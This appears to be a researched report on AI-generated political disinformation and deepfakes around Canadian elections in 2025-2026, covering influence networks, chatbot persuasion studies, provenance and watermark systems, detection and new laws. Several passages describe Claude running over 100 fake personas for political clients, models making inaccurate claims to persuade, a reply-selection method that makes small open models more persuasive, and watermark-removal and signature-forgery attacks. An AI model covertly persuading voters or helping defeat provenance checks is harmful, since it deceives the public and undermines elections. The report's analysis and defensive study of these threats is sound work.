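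They found the rest of the network by looking for the same formats, captions and typing errors on both platforms. Between 7 August and 4 November, the network grew from three active accounts posting two videos a day to 157 accounts posting 108 a day. TikTok labelled as AI-generated only 4% of the videos built on real creators' footage, and the operators disclosed AI use in none of them. All the accounts were still active on 11 November.

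Canada was the subject of 84% of the videos, and videos about its trade war with the United States drew 71% of the views. The average video got about 6,900 plays, but an invented story about a "48-hour ultimatum" from Donald Trump got 5.1 million plays, nearly a quarter of the total. The TikTok accounts had only about 30,000 followers in Canada and the United States combined, so most of the plays probably came from the platform's recommendations. Plays don't measure how many people watched, and someone who scrolled past after a second may have taken in nothing.

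The operators remain unidentified. Their activity dropped when it was night in East and Southeast Asia, and some accounts had Chinese-language settings or were registered in China. These are the only clues to the operators' country, and they are weak because people can buy accounts or hire someone abroad to run them.

Their motive is just as unclear. Unlike the YouTube and Facebook networks, this one had no visible way of making money, which might suggest a political purpose, but its messages were inconsistent. In late October one account posted six videos made from a single clip of the influencer Andrei Jikh. In one he appeared to say that Canada's economy was collapsing, and in another that Canada was building a future beyond the United States. Such contradictory messages might suit either a government that only wanted Canadians to argue or a business that was building up accounts to sell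 later.

### The Alberta referendum

Some of these videos appeared during the campaign for Alberta's referendum of 19 October 2026. The last of its ten questions asked whether the province should remain in Canada or begin the legal process towards a binding vote on separation. Just under 75% chose to remain, by 1,556,316 votes to 520,233. Turnout was 70.4%, according to Elections Alberta's *Referendum Official Results* (2026).

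Independence appeared much more popular on social media than in polls. Ross, Steel and colleagues (2026) found in *Alberta's Referendum, Online* that 114 accounts had received about half of all engagement with the subject on five platforms since January 2025. Of these accounts, 66 supported independence and 29 opposed it. The pro-independence accounts got about 80% of the engagement on relevant posts and their opponents about 10%, while polls showed that roughly two thirds of Albertans wanted to stay in Canada. Canadian Reporter claimed in its most popular video, which had 710,000 views, that 65% of Albertans openly supported separation or American statehood.

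AI images became a normal part of the campaign. Their share of pro-independence posts on X grew 3.5-fold from January 2025, and they made up nearly a third of shared images in some Facebook groups. Their use alone isn't evidence of a covert operation, because real supporters make AI images too.

Researchers disagreed about foreign interference. In September, Ross and colleagues reported no evidence of a covert, coordinated or disproportionate campaign by the United States or Russia. Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina thought interference was "very clear" and that Russian-linked actors were behind most of the attempts (Kanygin, 2026, *Russian-linked actors stoking division in Alberta separation debate, research says*). These positions are closer than they sound, because McQuinn was counting attempts, and many attempts can still be a tiny part of the conversation. He also heads Cipher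 AI, a company that monitors such activity. Aengus Bridgman, who worked on the McGill reports, said there was not enough evidence of interference, and his team thought foreign producers were mostly after profit (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Experts eye Alberta referendum as case study on impacts of artificial intelligence*).

No study has shown that AI-made content changed votes in Alberta. The margin was 50 points, so such content almost certainly didn't decide the result, and the side that dominated online lost badly. A smaller effect is possible, but to find one, researchers would need to compare voters who saw the material with similar voters who didn't, which is difficult when the platforms hold the data.

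*AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers' faces to spread political disinformation* (Serapio, 2026) reports that Cole Bennett, an influencer who was posting about the referendum, learned from his followers that somebody had put an AI voice over his videos. Even if the altered videos changed no votes, they harmed Bennett by taking away his control over what he appeared to believe.

### Operations abroad and reports by AI companies

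Operators in the United States have used invented people. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, The New York Times identified at least 304 TikTok accounts on which AI-generated influencers promoted Donald Trump, according to Media Confidential's *Fake Avatars Flooding Social Media* (2026). Trump reposted content from at least one, an avatar that spread false claims about California's governor. Viewers cannot compare an invented person with an original video, and there is no real person whose followers might raise the alarm. Many of the accounts have since disappeared, and the count does not show how many voters they persuaded.

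In *Cheap Tricks*, the research company Graphika also found that AI had made influence operations cheaper and faster to expand, and that these campaigns put quantity ahead of quality. The Canadian networks fit this pattern, which is close to the contributors' scenario of thousands of mediocre posts.

AI companies have different evidence about these operations because they can see what the operators type into their models. In May 2024, OpenAI described five covert operations it had stopped, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. It rated them on a six-level scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts, and rated none above the second level. By October 2025, it had reported on more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including some used for scams and hacking as well as propaganda.

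In April 2025 Anthropic reported on a commercial service that used its model Claude to run more than 100 fake social media personas for several political clients. Claude wrote their posts and decided when each persona should comment on, like or share a real user's post. None of the content went viral, but the personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. Reports like this one are good evidence of how operators work, but they can't reliably show how many there are, because AI companies choose which cases to publish and can't see what people do with open models on their own computers.

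### Persuasion by chatbots

The workshop's experts expected lifelike agents that respond in real time, but paid much less attention to what such agents could achieve by arguing with voters. Two large studies published in *Nature* and *Science* in December 2025 tested this.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes experiments run before real elections. In the American experiment, 2,306 people explained which presidential candidate they preferred and why, then chatted for about six minutes with a bot randomly assigned to support Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris bot moved almost four points towards Harris on a 100-point preference scale, while Harris supporters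 who talked to the pro-Trump bot moved a little over two points towards Trump.

The Canadian experiment took place in the last week before the April 2025 election, with chatbots arguing for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre. The effect on voters in Canada, and in a Polish experiment with more than 2,100 people, was nearly three times as strong as in the United States. When the researchers stopped the chatbots from citing facts and figures, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more traditional political ads*. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

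Somebody who goes from 10 to 20 out of 100 on such a scale still prefers the same candidate, so a ten-point shift doesn't mean that ten voters in a hundred change sides. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out, so the results may not apply to a real campaign.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Conversation was 41 to 52% more effective than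 a 200-word written message.

Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared, added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence worked much better, but the models often got those facts wrong. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, against 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The advantage seems to come from the number of claims, true or false, so an operator can change people's minds without disinformation in the strict sense.

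An operator doesn't need a leading company's model. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which of 12 possible replies would be most convincing, and sent only that one. This raised the persuasive effect of an open model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as GPT-4o at the time.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI with expert persuaders, including competitive debaters and professional canvassers. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. Among people who began by opposing the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human. The AI wrote 294 words per reply,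 while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The AI also raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, which shows an effect on behaviour, though donating to charity is very different from switching parties.

All these participants had signed up for a study and were paid. A covert operator would first have to draw voters into a long political conversation and keep them there. Hackenburg and colleagues said in 2025 that it was unclear how many people would have such conversations by choice. The 2026 paper cites reports that political campaigns and covert operations now hold two-way text conversations with the public, but nobody has measured how many votes these conversations change.

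Many voters already ask ordinary chatbots about politics without an influence operator prompting them. Before the Alberta vote, the McGill researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries questions such as whether taxes would rise in an independent Alberta. Ross and colleagues found that the answers were unpredictable and conflicting about half the time.

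## The recommendations and what became of them

The contributors recommended technical tools, new laws, action by platforms and public education. By December 2026 governments and companies had tried versions of all four, but not necessarily because of the report. The federal government, for example, linked its 2026 ban on election deepfakes to the public inquiry into foreign interference and to advice from election officials, according to the Saskatchewan news site paNOW.

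### Signed records and watermarks

Content authentication means attaching a signed record of origin to media so that viewers can check where it came from. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft and other companies founded in 2021. A camera that supports the standard creates a record for each picture, containing details such as the camera model and the time, and a hash of the image. The hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one pixel. The camera then signs the record with a private key, a secret number stored in the device.

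If someone crops the picture, the editing software describes the change in a new record, links it to the old one and signs again. gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026) describes the aim as a chain of custody that starts at capture. To check the picture, a viewer's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It then uses a public key, which anyone can have, to confirm that the matching private key made the signature, and checks that a trusted organisation vouches for that key. This proves which device or program signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the scene was real, because someone can photograph a deepfake on a screen.

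A watermark is a signal built into the media itself. Google's SynthID makes tiny changes to the pixels of an AI-made image, which people can't see but Google's software can detect. OpenAI also adopted SynthID in 2026, according to EBU Spotlight. Unlike a signed record, a watermark can survive a screenshot, but it carries much less information. It also doesn't help prove that a photograph is genuine, which a news agency can do with a signed record.

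An authentication mark can be removed, contrary to the report's claim that it "cannot be removed or faked". A screenshot is a new file without the signed record that serves as the mark, and platforms often delete the record when they compress an upload. The Washington Post called the same data "tamperproof", which could mislead readers in the same way. The check exposes any change to a signed record, but it doesn't prevent people from deleting the whole record. The picture then looks like the great majority of genuine pictures, which never had one.

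Faking a record is much harder, but it has happened. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer used a camera's multiple-exposure mode to get a valid signature on an image from another source. Watermarks can also be removed. That year Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo published UnMarker, an attack that works without access to the watermarking software. It cut the detection rate of even the most robust watermark they tested to 43%.

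### Do platforms show the records?

A signed record helps viewers only if the platform keeps it and shows it to them. In 2025 The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora and uploaded it to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was artificial, and the notice was hard to find.

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, ran a larger test that October. It published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally, which partly explains the missing labels.

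In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test on more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC, the press standards body whose label format Meta uses, then explained many of the remaining failures.

| Platform | AI content labelled | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Missed everything from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | Missed Google's version of the C2PA record |
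| YouTube | About 50% | Missed images from Meta |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed images from Meta |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Apparently didn't read C2PA records |

These are mostly coordination failures. Google and OpenAI used different versions of the C2PA standard, and Meta used the older IPTC format, so a platform that read only one kind of record missed the others. IPTC suggests that AI companies write both C2PA and IPTC records. The audit was also an easy test, since all three companies had promised to help identify AI content, while a forger can choose an open model that adds no mark.

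If only some deepfakes are labelled, viewers who get used to the labels might take an unlabelled one for a real video. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect with headlines. When they put warnings on some false headlines, people judged the false headlines without warnings to be more accurate.

The report's human rights paper also cautioned that records of origin must not reveal people's identities. Someone who films police violence may want to prove that the footage is genuine without telling the police who filmed it. A record with a location or a camera's serial number could expose that person, and a key that signs everything recorded on one phone would let an investigator connect an anonymous video to a family photograph.

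The C2PA standard doesn't require a name, and it lets people remove some details later. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, use a new key for each picture so that nobody can link two pictures through their signatures. The identity problem therefore has a technical solution. But if courts and newsrooms come to expect signed footage, they may distrust witnesses whose phones can't produce it, and there is no technical solution for that.

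### Detection

The contributors disagreed most clearly about detection, which means examining a piece of media itself to judge whether AI made or altered it. One called for heavy investment in detection tools, while another considered existing tools unreliable at scale.

Most detectors are neural networks trained on real and fake media to recognize the traces that particular generators leave, such as odd textures or a mismatch between lips and sound. A new generator leaves different traces, and compression can erase the ones a detector has learned, so a detector that does very well in the laboratory may do badly on a clip that people have forwarded many times.

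Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of sound and 1,975 images that had circulated online in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates real from fake, the best open-source detectors scored 45 to 50% lower on this material than on earlier test collections. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. The collection is now two years old, and the generators have improved since.

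AI companies also offer tools to detect content made with their own products. Indicator searched for such tools from 13 companies in August 2026, found six and fooled five. OpenAI's tool checks for both SynthID and C2PA records, but EBU Spotlight found that it accepted only still images and audio. It can also miss content that has been heavily compressed or was made with older OpenAI models. A negative result from such a tool is very weak evidence that content was not made with AI.

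Even a small error rate is a serious problem when a platform checks millions of images. The detector in the study of Canada's 2025 election had a false alarm rate of 0.8%. At that rate, a platform that checked 100 million genuine images a day would wrongly flag 800,000 of them. This supports the sceptical contributor's view of detectors when platforms use them to remove content automatically, but not when an investigator has a dozen suspicious clips and time to check each of them. Investment in detection is easier to justify for investigators.

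### The ban on election deepfakes

Canada's main legal response so far is Bill C-25, which became law on 18 June 2026 as the Government of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026). The old impersonation rule applied to people who falsely presented themselves as a candidate or official, or got somebody else to do so. Nichols (2026) explained in *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures* that the rule did not cover a forger who made a real party leader appear to say something.

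It is now an offence to create or distribute, "with intent to mislead", an image that people are likely to mistake for one of a protected person. The same applies to a convincing imitation of the person's voice, or a recording that falsely represents what the person said. Protected people include party leaders, candidates, people running for a nomination or a party leadership, and election officials. The wording doesn't mention AI, so it would also cover a human impression or a misleadingly spliced recording. The maximum penalty is a fine of $50,000 and five years in prison, and there is no time limit on prosecution.

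Prosecutors have to prove intent to mislead, so a voter who forwards a fake clip believing it is real commits no offence. Someone who shares an obviously fake picture of an opposing leader in handcuffs probably doesn't either. But the intent doesn't have to concern an election, so the offence appears to cover a fraudster who uses a party leader's face to sell a fake investment.

For parody, however, the accused must "establish" that the material was "manifestly" parody or satire, although prosecutors normally have to prove every part of a criminal case. This requirement could deter cautious satirists and might invite a constitutional challenge. It is also unclear how the rule applies when a joke is obvious on the comedian's own page but not after a stranger reposts the clip without its title.

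Another section makes it an offence to knowingly publish false information about matters such as who may vote, where and when to vote, or the results, in order to disrupt an election or affect its outcome. This would cover a message like the fake Biden call if it gave voters the wrong date. According to a Government of Canada backgrounder, the rule does not apply to views people hold in good faith.

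The law also applies outside Canada. The Commissioner of Canada Elections, who enforces it, may share information with foreign governments and, during an election period, ask a court for an injunction. The Commissioner normally has to give 48 hours' notice, which would be too long for a fake released two days before a vote, but the court can waive the notice in urgent cases.

None of this helps much against anonymous operators abroad. An injunction has to name somebody, and a hostile government is unlikely to hand over its contractors. Even a culprit who is identified may escape conviction. An American regulator fined Steve Kramer $6 million for the fake Biden call, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in 2025.

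The list of protected people also omits journalists and the influencers whose faces the "Stolen Faces" network used in 2026. The law concerns federal elections, not provincial votes such as Alberta's referendum, and it doesn't require platforms to label or remove anything. By contrast, a 2025 California law will require large platforms to show records of origin starting in January 2027 and bar them from knowingly stripping those records where that is technically feasible.

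### Two unfinished bills

Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act, would give Canadian platforms new duties. According to the law firm Blakes, the bill, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026, would create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce those duties. It covers seven types of harmful content, including intimate images shared without consent, hate and incitement to violence, but not political disinformation. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* also says that platforms would not have to monitor or remove all harmful content proactively, but would have to put systems in place that reduce people's exposure to it.

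Much of the debate has been about a different part of the bill, a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. The law professor Michael Geist objected that the bill leaves dozens of important questions to later regulations. He also reported in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) that the House of Commons heritage committee had planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. The bill was still before that committee in early December, and MediaPolicy.ca expected changes (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

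In November 2026, Saskatchewan introduced its own bill, which would require people to disclose their use of AI in certain circumstances. The province calls it Canada's first legislative framework for deceptive AI (Kervin, 2026, *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting deceptive AI content*). A disclosure rule is useful against a campaign that wants to stay within the law, but a covert operator will ignore it.

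### Sexual deepfakes

The most common harm the report names is deepfake pornography, which has little to do with elections. In 2019 the company Deeptrace found that 96% of the deepfake videos it counted online were pornographic, and the people in them had generally not consented. Such a video can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake, so labelling or detecting it doesn't undo the damage. It can also drive women out of politics or journalism.

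Canadian criminal law has treated sexual deepfakes of children and adults differently. The ban on child sexual abuse material covers synthetic images. In April 2023, a month before the workshop, a Quebec judge sentenced a man to more than three years in prison for making such videos with deepfake software. For adults, the offence of sharing intimate images without consent was written for real recordings. It requires that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when recorded, but a deepfake shows something the person was never recorded doing. In December 2025, the federal government introduced Bill C-16 to bring sexual deepfakes within the offence. Victims in some provinces can also sue. British Columbia's law, in force since January 2024, covers altered images and lets a tribunal order their removal.

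The European Union has also targeted the tools, through an amendment to its AI Act that bans "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026. This approach makes sense when one product can harm people faster than the police can investigate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, the chatbot built into X, produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026. The ban is much less of a deterrent to someone running an open model at home than to a company with European customers, so the EU still needs criminal law against individuals.

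### What platforms did about the Carney advertisements

During the 2025 election, a network of Facebook pages paid to show Canadians fake news stories and deepfakes of politicians, including Mark Carney. In *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*, Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues identified more than 40 such pages, and a week later they had found 83. Meta had removed 41% of the pages by the morning of 24 April, four days before the vote, and 55% by the end of that day. Slightly altered versions of the same Carney videos kept returning.

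The advertisers also hid the fake story from reviewers. Several of their websites showed it only to visitors with Canadian internet addresses, so a moderator who checked the link from the United States would have seen something innocuous.

Lavigne and colleagues then tested whether Meta could have caught the advertisements automatically. Llava:7b, a small model that runs on an ordinary computer, recognised political content in 94% of the advertisements and a politician's likeness in 90%. Recognising a famous face is much easier than detecting a deepfake, but genuine campaign advertisements contain the same faces, so Meta would still have to check who was paying. Nearly 40% of the advertisers had disclosed no location and none said they were based in Canada, which would have been a good reason to hold their advertisements for review. Meta has more control over advertisements than over ordinary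 posts because it takes payment before showing them.

Platforms have since announced stricter labelling rules. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (The News International, 2026). Over the following months it labelled only 4% of the "Stolen Faces" videos built on real creators' footage. In November X was testing automatic labels, according to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026). On 2 December *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Facebook would limit the reach of unlabelled AI content. Limiting reach could matter more than labelling, since these videos get most of their audience from recommendations, but Facebook first has to detect the AI content its users haven't labelled.

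Canada's Chief Electoral Officer, Stéphane Perrault, asked members of parliament on 3 November for labels that distinguish official information from AI-generated material, according to The Canadian Press' *Elections chief issues warning about AI's influence on voters* (2026). Official information is easier to label because this does not depend on forgers cooperating. Elections Canada can sign its own notices about where and when to vote, though it still needs platforms to display the signature.

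### Media literacy and warnings

Public education appeals to governments because it doesn't restrict speech, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2020) showed people short tips on spotting false news. In the United States, the tips increased the gap between people's accuracy ratings for mainstream and false headlines by 26.5%. The increase was 17.5% among educated internet users in India, but the tips had no clear effect in a mostly rural Indian sample.

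A common worry is that warning people about misinformation teaches them to doubt everything. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested media literacy tips, fact-checks and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These measures reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. The deepfake warnings that Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow tested similarly led people to doubt real videos. This matters because most of what people see is genuine.

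How much media literacy lessons help depends largely on what they teach. The News International reported that TikTok has helped produce a guide to recognising AI-generated content. Advice to look for strange hands or unnatural blinking goes out of date as generators improve, and it can lead people to reject real footage, as the claims about Netanyahu's "six fingers" did. A better habit is to leave the page and find out who is behind it and what other sources report, as professional fact-checkers do. Sam Wineburg and colleagues (2022) had teachers in an American school district give six 50-minute lessons on this method. The 271 students who took them improved significantly more at judging online sources than 228 students in ordinary classes. The study didn't test deepfakes, but the method doesn't depend on how realistic a fake looks.
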